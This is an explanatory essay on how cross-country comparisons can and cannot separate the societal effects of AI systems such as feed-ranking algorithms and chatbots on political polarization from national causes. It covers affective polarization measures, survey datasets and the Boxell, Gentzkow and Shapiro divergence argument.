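# Telling an AI system's societal harm apart from national context by comparing countries

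## The question: one AI system, many countries, different outcomes

Companies often release one AI system in many countries, and those countries then change in different ways. The AI system with the longest record of this kind is the feed-ranking algorithm, which chooses and orders the posts each user of a social platform sees. Critics blame it for several harms to society, above all political polarization. Many researchers track that harm as affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the others. Over the past four decades, people in many rich countries went online and joined the same few platforms. Yet *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, found that affective polarization rose in six of the twelve rich countries studied and fell in the other six.

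Both sides of a public argument have had to deal with this pattern. When the three economists released an earlier version of their study, covering nine countries, Brown University's *U.S. is polarizing faster than other democracies, study finds* (2020) reported their reasoning that the internet was unlikely to be a major cause of polarization, because internet use had risen sharply in all nine countries but polarization had risen only in some. Pratiti Raychoudhury, head of research at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later used the nine-country result to defend the company against an essay by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Raychoudhury (2022), in *What the Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy and Daily Life*, wrote that the evidence does not support the idea that Facebook is the primary cause of polarization. Haidt's reply, *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining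 Democracy*, opened with American events, including Donald Trump's tweets summoning supporters to Washington before the attack on the Capitol.

Neither the tweets nor the diverging trends show whether a platform caused harm. The tweets establish that people used a platform during a conflict, but the conflict might have happened without it. Polarization fell in Sweden, but it might have fallen further if Swedes had never joined Facebook.

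### Four terms

The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same country over the same period without the system. Suppose people in some country rate their own party 30 points above the others on a scale from 0 to 100. A platform arrives, and ten years later the gap is 40 points. If the gap would have reached 37 without the platform, the counterfactual is 37, and the treatment effect is the observed outcome minus the counterfactual, or 3 points. Nobody can observe the 37, and the gap in a neighbouring country without the platform, or in the same country ten years earlier, is at best an approximation of it.

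Exposure is the extent to which a country or group has access to a system or uses it. Access and use can differ, as when everyone in two countries can use a platform but people in one of them spend three times as long on it. It can also be unclear who is exposed, because someone who never opens Facebook may still argue with a cousin who does. Economists call this a spillover, an effect of exposure in one place or person on others whom the researcher counts as unexposed. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro faced this problem in an earlier study of the United States, which found that polarization had grown no faster among groups that used the internet more. In their brief for the Cato Institute, they acknowledged that spillovers were possible but thought they would need to be quite large, relative to the direct effect, for the internet to be the main driver of polarization.

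A confounder is another cause that affects the outcome and is also linked to exposure, so a researcher can mistake its effect for the system's. For example, a bitter election may make people dislike the other party more and also send them to their phones for news. Polarization would then be high in years of heavy platform use even if the platform had no effect on it. Averaging across many countries reduces the error from causes unrelated to exposure, because they raise the estimate in some comparisons and lower it in others. It does not remove the error from a confounder, which shifts the estimate in the same direction each time.

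### The basic equation

One equation holds all of these pieces. For country c in year t:

Y(c,t) = L(c) + T(t) + b(c) × E(c,t) + N(c,t) + e(c,t)

Term by term, it reads:

- Y(c,t) is the outcome, such as affective polarization in country c in year t.
- L(c) is the country's fixed level, the part that stays the same from year to year.
- T(t) is the common time change, whatever moved every country alike by year t. A pandemic or a worldwide recession belongs here.
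- b(c) × E(c,t) is the effect of one unit of exposure in country c, multiplied by the exposure of country c in year t.
- N(c,t) is the sum of the other national causes: elections, scandals, new parties, changes in television.
- e(c,t) is error, such as the luck of who answered the survey.

Researchers have to separate a country's fixed level of polarization from changes in it, because comparing levels in a single year can give a very different picture from comparing trends. The United States had the steepest rise among the twelve countries. But Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards global equity in political polarization research* that its absolute level is in the middle of estimates for 53 countries. Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya are among the high cases, and Japan and the Netherlands are among the low ones.

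The counterfactual is the same equation with exposure set to zero. Subtracting it from the observed outcome leaves b(c) × E(c,t), the treatment effect. The coefficient b depends on the country, c, because the effect may differ in size or direction between countries, which researchers call effect heterogeneity.

This is a simplification in at least two ways. It makes the effect proportional to exposure, so the tenth hour on a platform counts as much as the first. It also includes only each country's own exposure, which leaves out spillover across borders, such as the effect of German posts on Austrian readers.

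Most comparisons use changes in an outcome rather than its level. Subtracting an early year's value from a later one removes each country's fixed level. The remaining change is the sum of the change over time common to all countries, the system's effect multiplied by the rise in exposure, the change in national causes, and error.

### Two countries, one set of totals

In two invented countries, A and B, exposure to the AI system rises from zero to one unit. Polarization rises by 10 points in A and falls by 4 points in B. For simplicity, we assume the common time change and the error are zero, so each country's change in polarization is the effect of the system plus the effect of national causes.

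| Assumed effect of the system | Country A: effect + national causes | Country B: effect + national causes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in both | 0 + 10 = +10 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| +3 in both | 3 + 7 = +10 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| +10 in A, zero in B | 10 + 0 = +10 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

All three rows reproduce the totals exactly, but a government would draw quite different policy conclusions from each. Suppose the system's effect goes away when the system is switched off. Under the top row, switching it off would change nothing. Under the middle row, it would lower polarization by 3 points in each country, including B, where polarization is already falling. Under the bottom row, it would undo the whole rise in A and have no effect in B.

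Larger surveys would not help to choose between the rows, since they would only measure the +10 and the −4 more precisely. The 14-point gap between A's change and B's equals the difference between the AI system's effects in the two countries plus the difference between the effects of their national causes. If the system has the same effect in both countries, that effect cancels out, whether it is 3 points or 30. The gap therefore gives no information about a harm that the two countries share.

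A change over time that is common to all countries can also hide the system's effect. Suppose that something unrelated to the system lowered polarization everywhere by 3 points, while the system raised it everywhere by 3. The two cancel, so the changes due to national causes are again +10 and −4, as in the top row. When exposure rises equally in all countries, no calculation on these totals can distinguish an equal effect in every country from a common time change, so the evaluator needs places or people whose exposure differed.

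### Three readings of divergence

The rows of the table list three interpretations that an evaluator has to test against each other whenever a harm rises in some countries and falls in others.

Perhaps the system has no effect, and each country would have gone its own way without it. The nine-country argument leans toward this explanation, but its conclusion is weaker, that the internet is not a major cause. Raychoudhury likewise claimed only that Facebook is not the primary cause. The middle row of the table is compatible with these weaker claims. There, national causes account for 7 points in each country and the system for only 3, so the system is not the primary cause in either country, but it still makes both more polarized than they would have been. Public argument about platforms often confuses "not the main cause" with "no effect".

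Alternatively, the effect may be real but hidden by national causes. A national cause strong enough to explain why countries diverged is also strong enough to hide an effect of the platforms. To explain the American rise, Shapiro pointed to parties that had sorted themselves by ideology, race and religion, and to 24-hour partisan cable news. He also noted, according to Brown University, that public broadcasting received more public money in the countries where polarization fell than it did in the United States. If he is right that broadcasting matters, well-funded public channels may have pulled polarization down in those countries while the platforms pushed it up, and the surveys measured only the net change.

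The last possibility is that the effect itself depends on the country. Some direct evidence comes from deactivation experiments, in which randomly chosen users stop using a system for some weeks. In the United States, leaving Facebook reduced polarization. A replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found an increase, and Falkenberg and colleagues report evidence that the increase may come from people's lack of offline contact with other ethnic groups. A review of almost 500 studies from around the world, described in The Conversation, also found regional differences. According to ScienceBlog, harms such as polarization and falling trust were more evident in the established democracies of Europe and in the United States, whereas gains in political participation and information were most pronounced in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and Asia. The experiments deserve more weight than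 the review's regional pattern, because studies in different regions may also differ in platform, method and question, which could explain some of the contrast.

If effects depend on the country, evidence from one place is a poor guide to another, and the existing evidence comes disproportionately from the United States. Falkenberg and colleagues counted 1,309 papers on political polarization that mention a country in the title or abstract, and 650 of them mention the United States.

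Real cases can mix these readings. A system may raise polarization by 5 points in one country and lower it by 5 in another, while strong national causes also affect polarization in both. The system's average effect is then zero, which is correct but misleading about either country.

### Why feed-ranking algorithms are the precedent

Feed-ranking algorithms were the first AI systems that billions of people used. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026, including people who use only its messaging services. AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* suggests that recommendation algorithms, which include feed ranking, probably shape people's online experience more than any other type of AI.

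According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, these algorithms estimate how likely a user is to engage with each available post and order the posts by that estimate. Platforms define engagement differently. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube uses expected watch time. The order matters because most people never reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

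The essay also attributes many of the ills of social media to the algorithm and its users together. An algorithm that rewards whatever people react to will promote different posts in a country where people react to insults about the other party than in one where they react to football. Identical code can therefore have different effects in the two countries, so "the same system" refers to the software and not to what people see.

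Chatbots have now reached a comparable scale. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). Such chatbots run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Findings about the effects of feeds may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot writes its own answers while a feed ranks other people's posts. But the problem of inference is the same, since in both cases one company supplies one system to many countries, each with its own politics.

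*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of that problem in chatbot data. The researchers looked for a sudden change in users' conversations when the Associated Press called a US election. Affective polarization and ideological extremity rose in American users' conversations, while estimates for both measures clustered around zero in the rest of the world. American users also took political stances more often, with an 8.5-point increase even in political conversations that were not about the election. The platform, classification software and calendar window were the same for both groups, so a change in the chatbot or the software should have affected the foreign conversations too.

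In the equation, N(c,t) jumped in one country while the system stayed the same. An evaluator who had only the American data and knew only that chatbot use was growing might well have blamed the chatbot. The comparison does not rule out that the chatbot's replies amplified Americans' reaction to the news. Also, what people type to a chatbot is not the same as how they feel about their neighbours.

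### Where each design finds its variation

When exposure to an AI system is the same everywhere, its effect cannot be separated from other influences, so each research design depends on some difference in exposure. Trend comparison uses differences in how whole countries change over years or decades. Difference-in-differences relies on a system having reached some places and not others, or having reached them at different dates. Synthetic control uses a single country that departs from the rest, for instance because its government bans a platform that stays open elsewhere. Repeated experiments create the difference by randomly assigning who uses the system in each of several countries. Where a company has released a system everywhere on the same day, researchers use differences in use instead, such as those between occupations that rely on a chatbot daily and occupations that hardly use it.

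## Measuring polarization in a comparable way across countries

All these designs also need an outcome measured the same way in every country and year compared. This is hard for polarization because the word covers several different things and a change in a questionnaire can look like a change in the public.

### Dislike and disagreement

Affective polarization concerns feelings, such as hostility between parties. Ideological polarization is how far apart people or parties stand on a general scale, usually from left to right. Issue polarization is disagreement about specific policies, such as abortion law or taxes. Hostility and disagreement often go together, but Falkenberg and colleagues give exceptions. The Netherlands has significant ideological polarization without much hostility between parties, while Montenegro and Serbia have severe affective polarization although their main parties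 are largely moderate. An evaluator who measured only ideological polarization in Serbia could therefore miss most of the harm.

A left-right scale also misses disagreements that don't divide people into left and right. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines 1,378 survey questions to place 2.13 million people in 155 countries on five dimensions: social liberalism, economics, commitment to democracy, distrust of elites, and the role of religion in government. Iraq is at the 15th percentile of countries for disagreement about social issues but at the 88th for disagreement about commitment to democracy. In 62 of 154 countries, people disagree most about democracy or about elites. A single scale suits the United States unusually well because the correlation between people's social and economic views is 0.54 there, compared with 0.01 in the median country.

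The same study's results depend heavily on which questions the surveys ask. Distrust of elites is the sharpest division in 27 of the 42 countries where surveys cover only two or three of the five dimensions, but in only 5 of the 85 where they cover all five. Most African countries have the thinner coverage, so the researchers treat their African results as suggestive.

Questions about feelings avoid part of this problem, because people can rate parties whatever it is that the parties disagree about.

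### From ratings to an index

The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), with 50 as neutral. In a two-party country, researchers can subtract a respondent's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. This gap averaged 27.4 points among American partisans in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020.

With more than two parties, researchers need a rule for combining the ratings of all the others. Boxell and colleagues use this one for each respondent i who supports a party:

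g(i) = Σ w(p) × [R(i, own) − R(i, p)]

Here R(i, own) is respondent i's rating of their own party, and R(i, p) is their rating of another party, p. The sum covers every other party the respondent rated. Among survey respondents who support any of those other parties, w(p) is the share who support p, so dislike of a large party counts for more than dislike of a small one. A country's affective polarization is the average of g(i) over all partisans.

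Take an invented country with 100 partisans, of whom 40 support party A, 40 support B and 20 support C.

| Supporters of | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Weighted average of other parties | Own party minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 people) | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| B (40 people) | 25 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C (20 people) | 50 | 40 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

B has 40 supporters and C has 20, so B has a weight of two thirds and C a weight of one third when averaging the ratings by A's supporters. A's supporters give the other parties an average rating of 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 50 = 30, which is 50 points below their rating of A. The index for the country is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 42.

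Suppose next year's questionnaire leaves out party C. C's supporters drop out of the calculation, A's supporters have a gap of 80 − 20 = 60, and B's have a gap of 70 − 25 = 45. The index rises from 42 to 52.5, although nobody's feelings have changed.

The index can also stay the same while feelings change. If every rating in the table fell by 10 points, the index would still be 42, even though people had become colder towards every party. Something like this has happened in many democracies. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, used studies of 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 10, they defined in-party love as the rating of one's own party minus 5, and out-party hate as 5 minus the weighted average rating of the other parties. Ratings of people's own parties trended down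 in eleven of the twelve countries, and ratings of other parties in nine. The balance shifted from love towards hate in ten countries, significantly in six. In recent elections in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, hate was stronger than love. Yet the index measures only the distance between the ratings, which may not have grown in most Western democracies. If a platform made people dislike politics in general, the index might not change.

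### Putting 149 surveys on one scale

Boxell and colleagues built their series from 149 surveys that were not designed for comparison. Some interviewers asked how respondents felt about a party, others how much they liked it or sympathized with it, and the answer scales differed too. The economists converted every scale to run from 0 to 100, so an answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 25. They also dropped "leaners", people who name a party only when the interviewer asks a second time, because some surveys did not ask a second time.

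Stretching the scales to the same range does not remove differences in question wording. If Swedish interviewers always use a slightly different wording from Danish ones, the difference is part of each country's fixed level and drops out when a researcher compares changes. But a change of wording within one country can produce a false trend, just as a change in how hospitals record an illness can in health statistics. Comparing changes also does not correct for people in one country using more of the scale. In the first survey year, the standard deviation of the gap between own and other parties was 17.5 points in Denmark and 32.0 in New Zealand, so a rise of 5 points would be 0.29 standard deviations in Denmark and 0.16 in New Zealand.

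The economists recalculated the trends under several other choices. These are the slopes for three of the countries, in points per decade:

| Version of the index | United States | Switzerland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.6 | 5.1 | −0.3 |
| Only the two largest parties | 5.6 | 4.4 | 23.0 |
| All answers rounded to a five-point scale | 5.3 | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| Own party taken to be the one with the highest rating | 4.7 | 4.7 | −1.2 |
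| Leaners included | 5.1 | 3.8 | −1.1 |

Japan's slope of 23 points a decade comes from only three surveys, and its confidence interval runs from about −10 to +56, so it is nearly useless as evidence about Japan. Switzerland's lead on the five-point scale is also weak evidence, because it rests on only six surveys. The American slope stays between 4.7 and 5.6 throughout. We can therefore be confident that polarization rose steeply in the United States, but much less confident that it rose faster there than in Switzerland.

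Even within one country, the estimated trend varied with the question asked. For some years, American interviewers also asked a second question about the parties, with a different answer scale. Over those years, the main question produced a trend of 6.4 points per decade, and the second question's trend differed from it by 1.2 points per decade, with a standard error of 0.7. An evaluator could not tell a platform effect of one point per decade from the effect of choosing one question over the other.

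Another team's series for the same countries sometimes shows the opposite trend. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* (Garzia, Ferreira da Silva and Maye, 2023) uses 191 election studies from 18 democracies to compute two measures. One covers only partisans and weights parties by vote share. The other covers the whole electorate and measures the distance between each person's favourite party and the rest.

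Among British partisans, polarization fell in the economists' data but rose in that of Garzia and colleagues, who include three more early elections at which polarization was very low. Germany has the steepest fall in the economists' data, but Garzia and colleagues found almost no trend among German partisans, and one of the clearest rises of any country when they looked at the whole electorate. Part of the reason is that the economists used yearly opinion polls of West Germans, while Garzia and colleagues used election studies and included East Germans from 1990. The claim that polarization fell in Germany as people went online therefore depends on the choice of survey and population.

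Garzia and colleagues suggest a reason why hostility among partisans can diverge from hostility in the whole electorate. Fewer people in several countries now identify with a party, and those who still do may be the most committed. If lukewarm supporters stop identifying with a party, average hostility among the remaining partisans rises without anyone becoming more hostile. A platform that put people off parties altogether could raise the index in this way.

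### What the ratings pick up

Critics of platforms fear hostility between citizens, but survey respondents usually rate parties on the feeling thermometer. Someone may detest a party's leaders and get on well with neighbours who vote for it. In *Validating the feeling thermometer as a measure of partisan affect*, Gidron, Sheffer and Mor tested the thermometer in Israel, which has many parties, to see whether ratings of a party reflect feelings about its supporters and agree with other measures of affective polarization. According to the political scientist Isaac Mehlhaff, they do, and the ratings correlate with the social distance people keep and with discrimination in economic games.

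*What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization across Countries?* (Tichelbaecker, Gidron and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from ten countries with different party systems. Dislike of other parties went together with dislike of their supporters, but the strength of the link varied from country to country. So even if a platform raised hostility between voters by the same amount in two countries, measured dislike of parties might rise by 6 points in one and 2 in the other, which could be mistaken for a difference in the platform's effect. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* cites a more reassuring test, *This is not US* by Russo, Turkenburg and colleagues, in which several American-designed measures worked well across nine European countries. The respondents were students, however, who may understand such questions more uniformly than the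 general public does.

Long party lists are another practical problem. In *Establishing the Construct and Predictive Validity of Brief Measures of Affective Polarization*, a study of 66,880 people in 39 countries, ratings of three to five parties correlated strongly with ratings of the full list, provided that the chosen parties were large and ideologically diverse. But a short list can rank people or countries in nearly the right order and still shift the level of the index, as in the invented example where dropping party C added 10.5 points. Researchers who use a short list therefore have to keep it the same from year to year.

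The timing of surveys also matters, because hostility between parties intensifies during campaigns and declines afterwards. *Differentiating the Sources of Post-Election Partisan Affect Warming* (Gidron and Sheffer, 2023) starts from this finding and tests two possible explanations for the decline, that people who feel they have won become more generous and that parties that govern together come to like each other. If interviewers reach one country just before an election and another a year after, part of the measured difference between the countries will come from the timing.

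### The other datasets

The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES) is a common questionnaire that national teams add to their surveys after elections. It began in 1996 and covers many more countries than the economists' twelve. Respondents in every country answer the same questions at about the same point in the electoral cycle, which avoids several of the problems above. But the surveys are infrequent, so a study that relies on them has at most four or five points in time for each country.

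Some collections use ratings of party leaders where ratings of parties are missing. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva do this for Italy and Spain, where election studies have rarely asked respondents to rate parties. In Spain the two kinds of rating produce country scores that correlate at 0.95, which supports the substitution. But in the earlier study by Garzia and colleagues, Italy's trend was positive when they included the leader ratings and negative in the three surveys that had asked about parties. The Comparative National Elections Project (CNEP 2026) also used leader ratings for the affective indexes it released for 59 cases.

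Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, measure disagreement without using parties. Parties are a poor guide to disagreement partly because of sorting, which happens when people get better at picking the party that matches their opinions. Sorting moves the two parties' supporters apart on average even if no one's opinion has changed. The researchers instead use an algorithm to divide the sample, based on each person's answers on many issues, into the two groups that are most alike internally. They then compute how far apart the groups are (separation), how spread out each one is (dispersion), and how close they are to equal size. Polarization is greatest when the groups are far apart, compact and equal in size. In the United States it rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because separation grew from 2008 to 2020.

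The method works in countries with one dominant party or none, but it always produces two groups, even where opinion has no real division. The international data consist of 247 samples from 105 countries between 1999 and 2022, an average of just over two per country. Two observations are too few to determine when a change occurred.

Expert ratings are the remaining option. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks specialists on each country how far its society has split into hostile political camps, and combines their answers with a statistical model. The ratings are annual and cover nearly every country, including dictatorships where nobody can run an honest survey about parties. But experts may be influenced by the news, and one who believes that Facebook divides societies may rate a country as more polarized once Facebook is popular there. This would build the evaluator's hypothesis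 into the data used to test it. Young and colleagues object on similar grounds to an index from the Edelman Trust Barometer, which is based on asking citizens whether their country is divided, because people consistently overestimate how far apart political groups are.

### PolarCAP and the cost of smoothing

One dataset offers both survey data and a figure for every year. Mehlhaff, in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, presents the Polarization in Comparative Attitudes Project, or PolarCAP. It covers up to 92 countries over 49 years, from 1971 to 2019, with 4,508 yearly estimates of ideological polarization and 2,340 of affective polarization. He produces them with a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about the unknown quantities and revises them in the light of the data. For affective polarization it works like this:

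1. It takes the number of people who gave each answer on the thermometer in each survey.
2. It corrects those counts for the wording of the question and for the way people in that country tend to use the scale.
3. It connects the years. Each year's distribution of answers equals the previous year's plus a random step, a pattern that statisticians call a random walk. This fills in the years without a survey.
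4. It pools the ratings of all parties and finds clusters in them. In the United States in 2016 there was a cold cluster around 15 degrees and a warm one around 60.
5. It calculates what share of the total variation lies between the clusters and not inside them. Far-apart, tight clusters mean high polarization.

The third step can blur the sudden changes an evaluator is looking for. It follows an approach that Claassen (2019), in *Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion*, developed for data on support for democracy. Suppose a country's polarization is 40 until a platform arrives in 2010, then jumps to 50 that year and stays there. Interviewers ask about parties only in 2008 and 2012. A random walk between 40 and 50 passes, on average, through 42.5 in 2009, 45 in 2010 and 47.5 in 2011. The estimates therefore rise by only 2.5 points in the year the platform arrived, instead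 of 10. The rise also seems to start in 2009, before the platform existed there, so an evaluator might conclude that something else was responsible.

A survey in 2010 would help only partly. The model assumes one typical size of year-to-year change for all countries and years, which makes a sudden large jump look improbable, so it pulls the estimate part of the way back towards the neighbouring years. Mehlhaff's sources for ratings of parties cover at most 299 country-years, so at most about one in eight of the 2,340 affective estimates draws on a survey from the same country and year. He argues that the unbroken series let scholars test causal theories, which seems reasonable for slow-moving causes such as electoral systems but much less so for an event on a specific date.

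PolarCAP's affective scores also correlate only weakly with five other datasets (0.098 to 0.259) and with that of Boxell and colleagues (0.188). Mehlhaff replies that he is measuring a different and better concept, and that the other datasets don't agree well with each other either, since eight of the ten pairs correlate below 0.7. He compares his series with historical events, though he does not present this as a rigorous test. For instance, the series puts Mexico's lowest polarization around 2000, when voters united to remove the party that had ruled for decades. Users should worry that his method pools ratings regardless of who gave them. A country where everyone liked the governing party and loathed a fringe one would produce two clear clusters, even though its citizens were not divided.

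### Matching a dataset to a design

| Dataset | Coverage | Data points per country | Design it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxell and colleagues | 12 countries, 1967 to 2020 | 6 to 17 surveys; 42 for Germany | Long-run trend comparison |
| Garzia and Ferreira da Silva | 12 countries, 1961 to 2022 | About 12 elections | Long-run trend comparison |
| CSES | Dozens of countries since 1996 | At most 4 or 5 elections | Difference-in-differences with arrival dates many years apart |
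| Mehlhaff (PolarCAP) | Up to 92 countries, to 2019 | One estimate per year, mostly without a survey | Slow-moving national causes |
| Young and colleagues | 105 countries, 1999 to 2022 | Just over 2 samples | Comparing levels between countries |
| V-Dem | Nearly all countries | One expert rating per year | A check on survey results |

Synthetic control is the hardest design to find data for. It needs a long run of frequent observations from before the event, both for the country that banned or adopted a system and for the comparison countries. PolarCAP and V-Dem have such series, but PolarCAP smooths away sudden changes and V-Dem records opinions about them. A yearly national poll with a constant questionnaire, like the German one, would be better if enough countries had one.

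Designs that compare people within a country cannot use national indexes. A researcher studying differences in platform use needs individual responses from a survey that asked the same people about the platform and the parties. Researchers who run experiments can write their own questions and keep the wording, scale and list of parties the same before and after the experiment, and in every country where they repeat it.

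## What diverging national trends can and cannot show

The case against the internet as a major cause of polarization rests on the argument that a cause growing in every country cannot alone explain a harm that rises in some countries and falls in others.

In the January 2020 version of their study, Boxell and colleagues wrote it out as a model. On average, they supposed,

polarization(c,t) = a(c) + b × x(c,t)

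where a(c) is the fixed level of country c, x(c,t) is the suspected cause in year t, such as the share of people online, and b is its effect. If b is positive, polarization should rise wherever x rises, and it should rise faster where x rises faster.

In their August 2021 revision, American internet use rose by 3.37 percentage points a year and affective polarization by 0.56 points a year. If the internet explained the whole American rise, b would be 0.56 ÷ 3.37, or about 0.166 points of polarization for each extra percentage point of people online. German internet use rose by 3.87 percentage points a year, so with the same b, German polarization should have risen by about 6.4 points a decade, but it fell by 3.7 points a decade.

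The model simplifies the basic equation by using the same b in every country, leaving out any common change over time, and assuming that national causes average out to zero whatever path internet use takes. Boxell and colleagues admitted that these conditions were unlikely to hold and that a cause could be important even if it failed both predictions. But they thought anyone who claimed that such a cause was important should name a specific, plausible way the model is wrong.

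### The twelve trends

Boxell and colleagues fitted a straight line to each country's surveys, and then a line with a bend at 2000. The polarization slopes below are in points per decade. The last column shows the yearly rise, in percentage points, in the share of people using the internet.

| Country | Surveys | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Internet use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 | 3.37 |
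| Switzerland | 6 | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 | 3.90 |
| France | 6 | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 | 3.75 |
| Denmark | 12 | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 | 4.21 |
| Canada | 11 | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 | 4.04 |
| New Zealand | 10 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 | 3.90 |
| Japan | 6 | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 | 4.12 |
| Australia | 10 | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 | 3.80 |
| Britain | 9 | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 4.09 |
| Norway | 10 | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 | 4.03 |
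| Sweden | 10 | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 | 4.05 |
| Germany | 42 | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 | 3.87 |

The estimates show polarization rising in six countries and falling in six, but over the whole period the confidence interval excludes zero in only four: the United States and Denmark, where polarization rose, and Sweden and Germany, where it fell. Australia's estimate of −0.5 has an interval from −2.8 to +1.7, so polarization there may have risen. Still, the argument from divergence requires only one country where polarization clearly fell while people went online, and over the whole period both Sweden and Germany meet that condition.

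### Ranking the candidate causes

To check whether polarization rose faster where a suspected cause did, the economists estimated each country's trend in the cause and ranked the countries twice, once by that trend and once by the trend in polarization. The Spearman rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

r = 1 − 6D ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of countries and D is the sum of the squared differences between each country's two ranks. Identical rankings give r = 1, and exactly opposite rankings give r = −1.

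Ten of the countries have data on elite polarization, which is how far apart experts place the parties. The United States ranks first for both voter and elite polarization, so it adds nothing to D, the sum of squared rank differences. France ranks second for voter polarization but sixth for elite polarization, which adds 4² = 16. Over all ten countries D is 36, so the rank correlation is r = 1 − (6 × 36) ÷ 990, or 0.78.

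A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce that much agreement. The researcher keeps one ranking fixed and shuffles the other. Ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, and if the two trends are unrelated, each order is equally likely. The p-value is the share of orders with a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one. For elite polarization it is 0.011, or roughly 40,000 orders.

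These are the results for eight of the twelve candidate causes that Boxell and colleagues tested in 2021:

| Candidate cause | Countries | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite polarization | 10 | 0.782 | 0.011 |
| Nonwhite share of the population | 11 | 0.609 | 0.052 |
| Number of private 24-hour news channels | 11 | 0.380 | 0.251 |
| Match between party and ideology | 12 | 0.133 | 0.683 |
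| Trade as a share of the economy | 12 | 0.014 | 0.974 |
| Share getting news online | 11 | −0.255 | 0.450 |
| Internet use | 12 | −0.294 | 0.355 |
| Income inequality | 12 | −0.455 | 0.140 |

Twelve countries are very few for such a test. The correlation has to reach about 0.59, in either direction, before the p-value drops below 0.05. With eleven countries it has to reach about 0.62, which is why the correlation for the nonwhite share is just short of significance. By a standard approximation, a sample of twelve would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only a little more than one time in three, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.75 for an 80% chance of detection. The lack of significant associations for online news and trade is therefore weak evidence that they don't matter.

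The internet's effect is also hard to test this way because its use spread at such similar rates everywhere. In all twelve countries, the share of people online grew from almost nobody to most of the population, at between 3.37 and 4.21 percentage points a year. Suppose the internet really did add 0.1 points of polarization for every extra percentage point of people online, or 10 points once everyone is connected. It would then have added 3.4 points a decade in the United States, where use grew slowest, and 4.2 in Denmark, where it grew fastest. The test would almost certainly not detect that 0.8-point difference among national trends that range from +5.6 to −3.7.

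The negative correlation for internet use also means little, because it comes mostly from the United States, which has the steepest rise in polarization and the slowest rise in internet use. Without the United States, the same published slopes give a correlation of about −0.08.

The positive results warrant caution too. If none of the twelve candidates mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A simple correction for twelve tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and the p-value for elite polarization is above that. Trends in elite polarization are also poorly measured, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to +1.50 for the American one. The direction of causation is uncertain, since politicians may move apart because their voters have become hostile, as Boxell and colleagues acknowledge.

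### The years when the internet spread

A straight line from the 1970s to 2020 averages the internet years with two decades when hardly anyone was online. After 2000, the national trends look less divergent. Every country but Britain and Germany has a positive slope, and Britain's is practically flat. The slope was higher after 2000 than before in eleven of the twelve countries, including Germany, where the decline slowed by about half. The exception is Switzerland, which has three surveys on each side of 2000. In the median country, the slope was about 4 points per decade higher after 2000.

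This is roughly the pattern we would expect if all the countries shared a harm. If each country were equally likely to speed up or slow down, independently of the others, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that eleven or more of the twelve sped up.

But the 2008 financial crisis and many other things also reached every country, and these twelve trend lines can't distinguish their effects from the internet's. The individual slopes are also uncertain. The American slope after 2000 is the only positive one whose confidence interval excludes zero. In France, the economists' series switches to CSES data after 2000, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from the new questionnaire. The economists also repeated the rank test for internet use on the years after 2000 and found a correlation of −0.08, with a p-value of 0.80. That test can detect little, so this result is weak evidence.

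Haidt's objection concerns a still later period. He blames changes that Facebook and Twitter made between 2009 and 2012, which helped posts go viral. A line fitted over several decades would barely show a turn that began then. Haidt asked Gentzkow whether the economists could let the trend lines bend in the early 2010s, and Gentzkow replied that there was too little data after 2010 for a reliable analysis.

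The list of surveys supports his point. Sweden, one of the two countries with a clear fall, was last surveyed in 2010, so it has no data from the period that worries Haidt. For the 2010s, the argument from divergence therefore depends heavily on Germany, which has yearly polls up to 2018. But Garzia and colleagues, using election studies, found almost no trend among partisans there.

### Access to the internet and exposure to feeds

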